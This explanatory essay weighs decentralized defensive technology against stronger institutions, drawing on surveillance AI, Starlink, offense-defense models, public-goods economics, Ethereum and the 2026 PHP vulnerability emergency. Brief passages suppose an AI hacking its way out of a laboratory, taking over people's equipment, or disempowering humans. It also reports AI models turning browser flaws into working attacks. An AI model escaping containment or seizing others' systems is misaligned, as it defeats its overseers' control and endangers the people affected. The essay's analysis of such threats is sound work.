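There is good evidence that AI already helps governments suppress dissent. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. After local unrest, governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The sales also helped the companies innovate, so repression and technical progress reinforced each other.

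This supports Buterin's claim that AI strengthens rulers, but it falls far short of his worst case, a regime that can never fall. The study covers one country and one technology, and unrest declined without disappearing. MIT News reported that the buyers were local bodies such as municipal police departments, so Beijing still depended on local agents, though they had better cameras.

Nielsen asks why Apple, Google and Microsoft treat him much better than the Stasi treated East Germans, even though the companies know far more about him than the Stasi knew about them. The usual explanations are that companies can't imprison anyone and that customers can leave, but he finds these only partly convincing, because it's very hard to avoid all three companies. The ability to watch people doesn't determine how the watcher behaves. Laws, courts and competition probably explain some of the difference,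 and a program that concentrates on tools could neglect them.

### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides protective technology into four domains, two physical and two digital. The physical domains are large-scale defense, such as infrastructure that survives a war, and microscopic defense, such as protection from disease. The digital domains differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where agreement is easy, such as someone breaking into a bank account, while info defense covers disputed ones, such as a misleading post about a war. Fraud falls between the two, since some investments are obvious scams and others are matters of opinion.

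| Domain | Example | Who could still block or misuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large physical | Satellite internet that keeps a country online during a war | The company that runs the satellites |
| Biological | A nasal vaccine that local facilities can make from public instructions | Regulators and suppliers of ingredients |
| Cyber | A proof of citizenship that hides the citizen's name | The government that issues the passports |
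| Information | Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X when people who usually disagree both find it helpful | The owner of X |

The proof of citizenship uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A modern passport contains a digital signature from the government. A program on the holder's phone checks the signature and produces a proof that the check succeeded, leaving out the name and passport number. It can also produce a code that stays the same every time but doesn't identify the holder. A website can then let each citizen vote once without learning who anyone is. Buterin would also like such proofs to replace the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. These puzzles particularly burden people in poorer countries.

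All four examples still have a center somewhere. If a government issued 10,000 false passports, it could create 10,000 false voters, each with a valid proof. The technology does stop the government from seeing how each person voted, which is a real gain but a smaller one than removing the need for trust. Solar panels and batteries in every home come closer to Buterin's ideal, because nobody can switch them off remotely. He has asked whether someone could build electricity and food equivalents of Starlink, the satellite network that helped keep Ukraine online.

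Nielsen doubts that open-source software solves the problem either. In principle he can modify his web browser, but in practice he uses what its makers give him, and so does almost everyone else. He thinks that as people rely more on technology, toolmakers gain power over them, however benevolent the toolmakers are. AI might help people regain control by letting them ask for the changes they want, but Nielsen expects them to regain only some of it, because describing exactly what you want is a difficult skill.

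### What goes wrong when one part is missing

Buterin explains why he wants technology that is defensive, decentralized and fast-moving by considering what happens without each quality.

Some people want to accelerate decentralized technology of every kind, including weapons. This may prevent any one group from taking over the world. But if attack remains easy, there is a constant risk that a catastrophe will happen, or that someone will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. This approach also doesn't stop AI systems from disempowering humans as a whole.

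Buterin argues that accepting central control for the sake of safety, as others would, leaves people with no protection when the center is the problem. He also counts milder forms of control as a problem, such as biotechnology companies that resist public scrutiny of their food and vaccines.

A third group would keep defense decentralized but slow technology down. Buterin thinks slowing down gives up enormous benefits and rewards cheating, because whoever secretly continues will get ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a while, citing European food, which he considers healthier than American food, and the success so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

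Buterin has doubts about decentralization too, including the popular idea of having many competing superintelligent AIs so that none can dominate. Suppose one AI is 10% more capable than its nearest rival. If both double in capability every year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But if more capable AIs also improve faster, the lead can grow. For example, if each AI's yearly growth factor is proportional to its capability, the ratio between them squares every year, going from 1.1 to 1.21, then 1.46, 2.14 and about 4.6 after four years. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a single breakthrough could have an even more sudden effect.

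His experience with Ethereum supports the same conclusion. The share of the network running on its most popular software, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because the community worked to reduce it. Superintelligent AIs might not respond to that kind of pressure.

In the long term, Buterin would prefer that humans merge with AI, starting with tools that keep people involved at each step and later using devices that connect brains to computers. Wiblin compared this to building an airplane around a bird, which would only slow the airplane down. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence developed partly for social and political life, and that AI already learns from what humans have written. He conceded that competition might eventually push out the human part.

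### Paying for protection

Nielsen's main economic criticism is that markets supply too little safety because it is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin's approach, d/acc, makes the problem harder because it requires inventors to give up much of the control that lets a company charge for what it makes. In 2025 Buterin accepted that this hinders many traditional business models, and that the leading projects in most of his chosen fields were proprietary.

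He hopes to fund such work without letting a small committee pick the winners. One method is quadratic funding, in which a sponsor provides a pool of money and the public's donations determine how it is divided. For each project, the formula adds the square roots of the donations and squares the total, which rewards projects that many people value. If 100 people give $1 each, the project should receive (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the project should receive (√100)² = $100, so the pool adds nothing.

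Quadratic funding also rewards cheating. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts looks like 100 separate donors. Two real people can do even more damage by giving a billion dollars each to their own project. The formula would entitle them to another $2 billion, so they would take nearly all of a smaller pool and get their own money back. Buterin has designed a version that caps the matching money for each pair of donors. With *k* accounts, an attacker can then extract at most a constant times *k*², however much the accounts contribute. Because the limit depends on the number of accounts, it is important to know whether each one belongs to a different person, which again means relying on passports and whoever issues them. Someone also has to fund the matching pool.

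Harmful projects are another problem. Buterin notes that a fully neutral system would fund both sides of a war. When he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding on Gitcoin, a platform that uses this method, many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to punish harm than to reward good work, and that even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. This is one of his better arguments for defensive technology, because secure computers reduce the need to hunt down every hacker and the need for an authority that can do so.

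### What counts as defensive

Even a generous funder would have to decide which technologies count as defensive. Nielsen points out that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. He also notes that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that wouldn't make the vaccine a weapon. In the essay Nielsen was discussing, Buterin had compared defense to freedom, which people find a useful principle even though they disagree about where it begins and ends. But Buterin is cautious about military technology. He told 80,000 Hours that someone might start building weapons because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that the important war is in Gaza.

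The label is also easy to misuse. Buterin said that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people change their behavior by about 10% and mostly redescribe what they were already doing. An AI company could call its next model defensive without changing its plans. He agreed that good ideas need enforcement by people who care about the goals, but said that every ideology has this problem. That's true, but d/acc is especially vulnerable because so many technologies can be used for both attack and defense.

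Another objection is that many of Buterin's defenses could take decades, while very powerful AI might arrive within five years. He answered that his own estimates ranged from five years to 500, so some work on every timescale made sense. In 2025 he called the objection the most compelling criticism of his essay, and in response he added legal liability and an emergency pause on AI hardware to his program.

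The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued that AI may inherently favor attack. Powerful AI would speed up research in many fields at once, and an advantage for attack in just one of them could be enough for a catastrophe. If each of ten fields had an independent 90% chance of favoring defense, the chance that all ten did would be only about 35%.

Buterin told Wiblin that strong defense in one field can make up for weak defense in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. A strong defense can compensate in this way when an attacker has to get past it. Secure computers would stop an AI that needs to hack its way out of a laboratory, for example. But someone who already has a deadly virus can release it without hacking anything.

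Nielsen takes this worry further with what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks the only workable protection is for people not to discover them, which d/acc offers no way to ensure. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he was open to slowing down specific fields if that proved necessary over the next decade.

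## Who has to act for a defense to work

The name d/acc combines two properties, "defensive" and "decentralized." A defensive technology helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone attack them, while "decentralized" refers to who controls it. Buterin wants both, but a technology can have one without the other. A lot of protective technology has an owner who can switch it off, and some technology that nobody controls is dangerous.

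| | Many people control it | One body controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly protects | An air filter; a public vaccine recipe | A missile shield; a satellite network that keeps hospitals online |
| Mostly helps attackers | Public plans for a weapon that anyone could build | A nuclear arsenal; a spy agency's collection of secret software flaws |

Buterin wants people to build things that belong in the top-left cell. He says in *d/acc* that some people use his label for work in the bottom-left cell and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Several important technologies are harder to place than these examples.

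### Starlink and its owner

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls resilient infrastructure such as Starlink even more underrated than missile shields. Starlink is physically decentralized, with thousands of satellites, but a single company, SpaceX, owns it.

Buterin had separated these senses in a 2017 essay, which FEE's *What does decentralization really mean* reprints. Architectural decentralization depends on how many machines make up a system and how many can break before it stops. Political decentralization depends on how many people or organizations control those machines. Logical decentralization depends on whether both halves would keep working if the system, including its users, were cut in half. The English language is decentralized in all three senses, and a traditional company in none. A blockchain is decentralized in the first two senses but not the third, because everyone has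 to agree on one record. A reply on the website of a16z, the investment firm Andreessen co-founded, argues that only the political sense is useful, and that engineers already have better words, such as "redundant", for the architectural one.

Starlink shows why it helps to distinguish the three. According to a Reuters investigation published in Insurance Journal (2025), Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, and more than 50,000 terminals had been sent to Ukraine. These numbers make the network hard to jam or destroy. But according to three people familiar with the events, Elon Musk told his engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during Ukraine's counteroffensive of September 2022. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. A Ukrainian military official blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops in Beryslav, which Ukraine later recaptured.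 SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't identify any errors.

Starlink's network is also logically centralized. In July 2025 a fault in its internal software took the network down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported losing service along the entire front.

Control became an issue again on October 14, 2026, when Ukrainian forces had trouble with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. According to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026), military officials said the restrictions disrupted some missions, and Ukrainian media reported the next morning that service had fully resumed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) attributes its headline claim to two US officials and a Western official. Other sources told Axios that the administration had nothing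 to do with the restrictions. Musk said US authorities own and control Starshield, while CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk. These accounts disagree about who gave the order, but none attributes the decision to Ukraine.

It is also unclear whether Starlink is defensive. It let Ukrainian officials reach government records after the invasion, but it lets drone operators find and hit targets, and some sea drones carry Starlink antennas. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2023 that the company never intended Ukraine to use it for offense and had taken steps to prevent this. Ukraine could reply that sinking an invader's ships is defense, but in practice whoever controls the signal decides which uses to allow.

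One remedy is to use several systems with different owners. Poland uses Starlink alongside other military and commercial systems, and its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters that in wartime "you want duplicated systems". A country could get some political decentralization this way without launching its own satellites. But in mid-2025 the nearest rival, OneWeb, had only about 650 satellites, and an industry analyst said that no other system could yet replace Starlink.

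A public vaccine recipe is much closer to Buterin's ideal. Once people have copied it, nobody can withdraw it the way a company can withdraw a signal. It is still logically centralized, because every facility follows the same instructions and would reproduce any mistake in them. Publication at least gives outsiders a chance to find such mistakes.

### When both sides invest more

A program that finds software flaws doesn't belong in either row of the table, because it helps whoever runs it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that if attackers and defenders both get a better program, which side gains depends on how much both already invest.

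In their model, a system has a fixed number of undiscovered flaws, *N*. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and attackers can only use the flaws that defenders missed. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*). With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
| --- | --- |
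| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort on both sides mostly helps attackers. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further effort on both sides leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. An enemy can march around a wall that covers half a border, but may be stopped by one that covers the whole border.

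The pattern appears if four conditions hold. First, fully covering any one point makes that point nearly safe. Second, defenders can cover every point if they spend enough. Third, attackers can find gaps if defenders spend less than that. Fourth, the attack succeeds at least partly if one point is breached, and fails if none are.

The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws, but real defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which they think may happen with highly optimized tools. Finally, the model treats everyone who wants a flaw fixed as a single defender, so a flaw becomes harmless as soon as any of them finds it. In reality, each operator still has to install the repair.

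Missile defense probably doesn't follow the pattern. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits, then ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. To reduce that to one, the defender needs 200 interceptors, two for each missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who use the example of a warship, doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the air to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

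As both sides spend more, a missile shield could become less effective even though it is built only for protection, and a flaw-finding program could come to favor defense even though attackers use it every day. People who want to accelerate defense therefore have to consider how much both sides are likely to invest, as well as what a tool is for.

Dividing control can also affect the balance between attack and defense, but whether it helps the defender depends on how many of the parts have to survive. In his 2017 essay, Buterin supposed that a building worth $10 million costs $100,000 to destroy, while one worth $1 million costs $30,000. Replacing the large building with ten small ones would raise the cost of destroying everything from $100,000 to $300,000. But if the attacker only needs to destroy one of the ten, the cost falls to $30,000.

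### The sum, the best and the weakest

Economists used to assume that people's contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines the level everyone gets, just as the weakest link determines the strength of a chain. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution does, as when many people compete for a single prize that would benefit the whole community.

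The economist Varian applied these types to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and illustrated them with city walls. A wall's strength can depend on the total work of its builders. If the wall varies in height and the enemy attacks the lowest part, everyone's safety depends on the builder who did the least work. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

In one example, five defenders have protection levels of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 1. The sum is 27, the best shot is 9 and the weakest link is 1. A funder can add three units of protection.

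| Who gets the three units | Sum | Best shot | Weakest link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| The strongest defender | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| The weakest defender | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| All five equally | 30 | 9.6 | 1.6 |

If protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, it makes no difference who gets the money. For a best-shot good, the funder should give everything to the strongest defender, and for a weakest-link good, everything to the weakest. Splitting the money equally does poorly in the last two cases, even though it may look fairest.

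Improving the weakest link also takes more units as the minimum rises. Raising the minimum from 1 to 4 takes three units, one per level. Two defenders are then at level 4, so each further level takes two units, then three from level 6 and four from level 7. Once all five defenders are at level 9, each further level takes five.

Many threats to a shared network are weakest-link problems. An intruder who steals a password from one clinic may be able to read the records of every hospital connected to it, and a patch protects only the systems whose operators install it. Finding a vaccine is more like a best-shot problem, because one success is enough if everyone can copy it. Cleaning a city's air is closer to a sum, since each filter removes some of the virus people would otherwise breathe in and pass on. Buterin imagines a future pandemic in which it is enough for 60% of people to wear masks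 when a detector beeps and stay home when they test positive.

Some protections work independently of one another. A home battery keeps one family's lights on during a power outage, whatever the neighbors do. Distributed defense works best for such protections because the people who buy them benefit without having to coordinate.

For best-shot goods, a rich central institution has an advantage because it can put more money behind one effort than thousands of small groups could. But nobody knows beforehand which laboratory will succeed, so it may be wiser to fund several independent attempts. The successful laboratory then has to share its result. Combining central money, separate teams and open publication would suit both proposals fairly well.

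Weakest-link goods, where everyone's protection depends on the weakest defender, are harder for d/acc to provide. A better tool that people have to seek out will mostly reach those who already take security seriously, leaving the weakest defenders no better protected. A central institution can find those defenders and help them, or require a minimum standard. Automatic updates can also reach them, but a company that sends updates to everyone could spread a mistake overnight.

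### When one failure is enough

Suppose ten defenders each fail 30% of the time, independently of one another. If an attacker needs only one of them to fail, the chance that all ten hold is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the attack succeeds about 97% of the time. If the attacker needs all ten to fail, the chance of success is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

With equally good defenders, a vault behind ten layers is extremely safe because an attacker has to get through all of them, while a vault with ten doors is almost unprotected because the attacker needs to get through only one. For the attacker's chance of getting in through the ten doors to fall to 30%, each door could fail only about 3.5% of the time.

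Deterrence may make this a little easier. Varian also models a contest between a single defender and a single attacker. If effort is less burdensome for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender only has to do enough to keep the attacker deterred. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to do as much as possible and the attacks continue. But an attacker deterred from one target can still try another, so deterrence also depends on the weakest defender.

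The six-in-a-million figure holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw defeats all ten layers together, and that each layer still fails 30% of the time overall. The chance of losing all ten is now at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high as before. An inspector who tested the layers one at a time would see the same 30% failure rate and might not notice any difference.

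For the ten doors, the shared flaw lowers the attacker's chance only slightly, from about 97% to 96%, because more of the failures happen at the same time. So keeping defenses different from one another matters most when they back each other up.

In 2017, Buterin warned about shared flaws. An aircraft with four engines should be much safer than an aircraft with one, but not if a rogue factory employee introduced the same fault into all four. He listed ways a blockchain could have a similar weakness. All of its computers might run the same software, a government might seize most of them because they are in its country, or a company that built most of the hardware might give in to pressure to add a way to shut it down.

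### Leaving the work to others

People who benefit from a shared protection can leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide weakest-link goods less, and best-shot goods more, than goods for which everyone's contributions add up. With a best-shot good, everyone can hope that someone else will do the work. Someone who slacks off on a weakest-link good lowers everyone's protection, including their own. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

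In laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, as the theory predicted. But their participants took turns. Varian shows that taking turns solves a problem that can otherwise arise with weakest-link goods, where people do very little because they expect others to do very little. When each person can see what the others have already done, the group reaches the highest level that its least motivated member will accept. Website owners usually can't see one another's security. Publishing a list of who had installed a patch might help them cooperate, but attackers could read it too.

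Varian's model also shows that protection can be poor even when there is little free-riding. Suppose five hospitals share a network and value it equally, and each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Four have good security staff, and each would stop adding protection once the chance of failure fell to 10%. The fifth is small and has no security staff, so effort costs it five times as much, and it would stop at 50%. On a weakest-link network, the other four gain nothing by doing more than the fifth, so the network has a 50% chance of failing.

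If the five hospitals decided together, they would reduce the chance of failure to 18%. The four larger ones would still benefit even if they paid the small one to do the extra work. If their efforts instead added up, one large hospital acting alone would reduce the chance of failure to 10%, while the best joint decision would reduce it to 2%. So in this example the shortfall is much worse for the weakest-link good, the opposite of Hirshleifer's result. His result holds if all five hospitals have the same costs, because then each would choose 10% and so would the group.

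Who has to act matters for AI because the people who need protection differ enormously in skill and money. Varian finds that as more people with different costs join a system, it becomes more reliable if their efforts add up, because the group is more likely to include someone very capable. A weakest-link system, which depends on whoever does the least, becomes less reliable because the group is also more likely to include someone very incapable.

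Attackers can free-ride as well. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models defenders who depend on their weakest member and attackers who need only one good attempt. In some outcomes, the attackers who most want to win leave all the work to one who wants it less. Free-riding hurts attackers less than defenders, because one attacker can succeed alone.

The law can change these incentives. When efforts add up, Varian finds that a court should charge the full cost of a failure to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For weakest-link goods, everyone has to act, so the court instead needs a negligence rule, under which people pay only if their effort fell below a set standard.

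Buterin suggests a related rule for AI, which would make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, while causing a catastrophe. This would give every owner of a poorly protected server a reason to protect it better. By Varian's reasoning, the rule should spare owners who had taken proper care, so a court or regulator would have to decide what proper care means. The liability rule would also do little to motivate an owner too poor to pay the damages.

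### Funding what everyone uses

Free-riding is the main reason Buterin puts so much effort into public-goods funding. Quadratic funding, which gives the most matching money to projects with many small donors, has problems besides fake accounts and harmful projects. He reports a common criticism that it quickly becomes a popularity contest in which developers spend much of their time campaigning. Money goes to apps that people see every day and not to the software those apps depend on, such as, in his example, a component that one person in Nebraska maintains.

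Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has experts award money to projects for work already done. A small group of experts is less influenced by popularity, but Buterin acknowledges that it is more influenced by whether a developer knows its members personally.

His most recent attempt, deep funding, starts from the observation that people are bad at judging value in the abstract. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. So jurors in deep funding judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much, instead of how much a project is worth to humanity. Their answers form a map of which projects depend on which others.

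For example, a donor might give $1,000 to a password manager. If the map assigns 40% of the credit to an encryption library that the password manager uses, the library's share is $400. If a quarter of the library's value comes from an older program for generating random numbers, that program gets $100 of the $400. The person in Nebraska gets paid even though the donor has never heard of the program.

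A real map would have too many connections for jurors to judge them all. Instead, anyone can submit an AI model that estimates every connection, and each juror carefully considers a small random sample. The final answer is the weighted combination of models that best matches the jurors' judgments. Buterin describes AI as the engine in this process and humans as the steering wheel.

Deep funding is less of a popularity contest, but it has other weaknesses. Similar AI models may make similar mistakes, and a small sample may not reveal them. Developers of the models are rewarded for predicting the jurors' opinions, including their prejudices. The map is used to divide donations, but people still have to choose to donate. Buterin wants these methods to fund public goods only about as well as markets fund private ones, and he points out that markets are far from perfect.

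These methods reward people who make useful things, which helps with best-shot goods, but they do much less for weakest-link goods, where the money should go to whoever is doing worst. A small hospital that has ignored its security for ten years won't earn a reward for valuable contributions, but the next dollar may do the most good there.

### How Ethereum became less dependent on Prysm

Ethereum is a useful test of distributed defense because its members tried to make their failures independent. The computers that maintain its record can run any of several programs, or clients, written by different teams. By 2023 the community's efforts had cut the share running Prysm, the most popular client, from above 70% to below 45%.

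The reduction helped on December 4, 2025, when a bug hit Prysm shortly after a network upgrade. The bug knocked nearly all Prysm computers offline, according to *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025). At the worst point, the network missed more than 30% of its scheduled chances to add transactions. But the other clients kept working, and the network never stopped finalizing transactions (making them permanent).

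Prysm's developers credit the variety of clients for this. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* explains that if the faulty client had run more than a third of the network, finalizing would have stopped temporarily. A faulty client with more than two thirds could make a false record permanent. Even at the 45% share that Buterin was pleased with in 2023, a client with a bug like this one would have stopped the network from finalizing.

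Ethereum therefore differs from both the ten doors and the ten layers. It can survive many of its members failing at once, but not more than a third, so members have to care which software the others choose. But a person choosing a client has a reason to pick the most popular one, since it probably has the best support. Buterin describes Ethereum as an attempt to achieve the aims of antitrust through social pressure rather than government.

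Ethereum needed coordination to spread its members across different clients, and in an earlier emergency its community agreed on and released a fix within six days. But the more easily members can coordinate, the more easily some of them can conspire against the rest. In 2017 Buterin questioned whether Bitcoin's operators were independent when those controlling 90% of its computing power could appear together at one conference. He saw no simple way to encourage good coordination while preventing the bad kind.

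Ethereum has advantages that most defenders lack. Many of its members are technically skilled, they have money at stake, and they can choose among several working clients, the programs that run the network. The owner of a school website may have none of these. Ethereum shows that a decentralized group can manage a shared danger without a government, but somebody has to organize the effort.

### What each model assumes about defenders

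Both models need capable and motivated people. Stronger institutions need a few of them at the center. Distributed defense can tolerate a bad leader, but it may need nearly everyone to do their part, depending on the threat.

| | Stronger institutions | Distributed defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | A few leaders can tell good advice from bad and know when to overrule a machine | Ordinary people can use the tools correctly, or the tools work without them |
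| Motives | Leaders want to prevent harm even when voters or competitors reward something else | People want to protect themselves, and enough of them will also protect others |
| Resources | The center can afford the best tools and is willing to spend money on the weakest defenders | Protection is cheap enough for small groups, or donors pay for what they can't afford |
| Accountability | Outsiders can examine a bad decision and remove the person who made it | Users can tell when a tool is failing them and have another one to switch to |

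## Software security: who finds and fixes the flaws

Buterin and Hendrycks's team both want better cyberdefense, so software security is the fairest test of their proposals. Programmers introduce flaws by accident, and some go unnoticed for decades. After someone finds one, several groups have to act before users are safe.

| Step | What happens | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Someone finds the flaw and confirms that it is dangerous | Anyone with the skill and the tools |
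| Private report | The finder tells the people who maintain the software, and both sides keep quiet | The finder and a small trusted group |
| Patch | Maintainers write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else | The maintainers |
| Release | Maintainers publish the patch for everyone | The maintainers |
| Installation | Operators replace the old version with the new one | Every operator, or a company acting for many of them |

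The work of finding flaws and installing fixes is distributed, but the steps in between are centralized, even for open-source software, because only a few maintainers can publish an official release. A company such as Apple can also centralize installation by updating its customers' phones automatically.

Attackers may find a flaw before any defender does and exploit it while no patch exists. They may also wait for a patch, study it to learn what it repaired, and attack whoever hasn't installed it. Releasing a patch therefore protects people who install it quickly but increases the danger for everyone else.

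### What AI systems found and repaired

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that future systems would "not only flag security vulnerabilities but also fix them". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. Seven finalist teams then ran their AI systems on about 54 million lines of code, with no human help allowed after the start. Teams scored points for finding and repairing flaws, and more points for speed and accuracy.

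DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the numbers were 22 and 15. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152, so a small project could run one every month for less than $2,000 a year.

A task was a piece of code to examine, so the cost of each flaw found could be higher or lower than $152. The organizers also knew where they had planted the flaws and had tests ready to check the repairs. A real maintainer has to worry that a patch will break something no test covers. Still, the contest showed that the first and third steps in the table no longer always need a human expert.

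The contest's funding suited both proposals. A government agency paid the prizes, separate teams tried different designs, and the finalists released their systems as open source. A country that wants more defensive tools can fund a similar contest without giving anyone control over how people use the tools.

AI has also found flaws in popular software outside contests. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had discovered a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. Google believed only attackers had known about the flaw and that they were preparing to use it. In March 2026 Anthropic and the browser maker Mozilla reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

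Anthropic then tested whether the same model could turn Firefox flaws into working attacks. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which seemed to favor defenders, who only need to find a flaw to fix it. In April Anthropic repeated the test with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and got 181 working attacks. Within about a month, the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it had mostly closed for that model.

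Maintainers have more reports than they can handle, so they put off fixing flaws that look impossible to exploit. When AI makes exploitation easier, some of those flaws become practical to exploit, and perhaps no one will go back to check them.

AI has also made private reports harder to manage. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 he stopped paying people who reported flaws in it, because worthless AI-written reports had overwhelmed his team. A few months earlier, he had praised a researcher whose AI tools had found dozens of real bugs.

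Suppose a maintainer receives 100 reports a month, spends an hour checking each and finds that five are real. That is 20 hours of checking for each real flaw before anyone starts on a patch. If better AI raises the share of real reports to half, the checking falls to two hours per real flaw, but the maintainer now has 50 patches to write or review. A volunteer with a day job could not manage either workload.

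Attackers can also run a program that searches for flaws, so it isn't one of the clearly defensive techniques that Hendrycks and colleagues asked for. Tools that sort reports, write patches or help operators install them come much closer, and they help with the steps where work is now piling up.

### How two flaws in PHP became an emergency

The PHP scare of October 2026 began in 2024. According to Whittaker, researchers found several worrying bugs in the language that year, but the bugs were left unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says a small team of maintainers knew about them.

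In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the first of two critical flaws while auditing PHP's source code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI paid for the audit through its Patch the Planet initiative. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Google's security team Wiz found the flaws independently weeks later, using its own tool along with models from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif, more cautiously, said it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

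Two teams found the flaws within weeks of each other using ordinary tools, so a criminal could have found them too, and someone may have. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on October 17 Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on one of the decoy servers it runs to study attackers. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned about the flaws.

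The maintainers spent weeks preparing the repair in secret with the largest web hosts, so that these companies could protect their customers before the public release on October 21. This was an efficient use of central institutions, because one host may run millions of sites. But each company that knows the secret may leak it. If each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten companies and 39% with fifty. Including the largest hosts is worth that risk, but a host with a few hundred customers adds just as much risk and protects far fewer people.

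On October 20 a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News revealed that PHP would soon patch two severe flaws, and listed their official identifiers and the affected versions. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post overstated the severity and gave the wrong release date. Attackers could still learn from it where to look, a day before a public patch was available. PHP's security team confirmed the schedule and reserved the right to release the patch early.

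The European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, advised organizations that couldn't patch immediately to consider isolating their sites from public networks. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline.

Taking a site offline is one of the few defenses that work without a patch, and operators can do it without anyone's permission. But they needed a warning, and government agencies were well placed to give one that people would believe. Like the minister deciding on a precaution, an operator has to compare the harm of acting with the harm of not acting. A day offline does a university much less harm than a break-in, but the right choice could be different for a shop that depends on online orders.

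The emergency releases came out on October 21. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet-security company Cloudflare, said the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions. Many defenders learned about the patch at the same moment as the attackers, so how quickly they installed it mattered a great deal.

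Operators had trouble installing the new version. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had it. PHP no longer maintains version 8.1 or earlier, so people running those versions had no official patch and had to upgrade, which can break a website. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions.

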